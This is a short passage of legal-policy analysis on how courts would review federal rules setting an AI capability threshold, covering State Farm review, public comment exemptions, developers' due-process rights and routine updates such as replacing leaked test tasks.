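Even with an exemption from public comment, courts would still apply the *State Farm* test unless Congress also barred judicial review. Developers would also keep their constitutional right to reply, since the California court held in Anthropic's case that following a statute does not by itself satisfy due process. Congress could reduce the burden by exempting routine updates to the capability test, such as replacing leaked tasks, while keeping public comment for the threshold.
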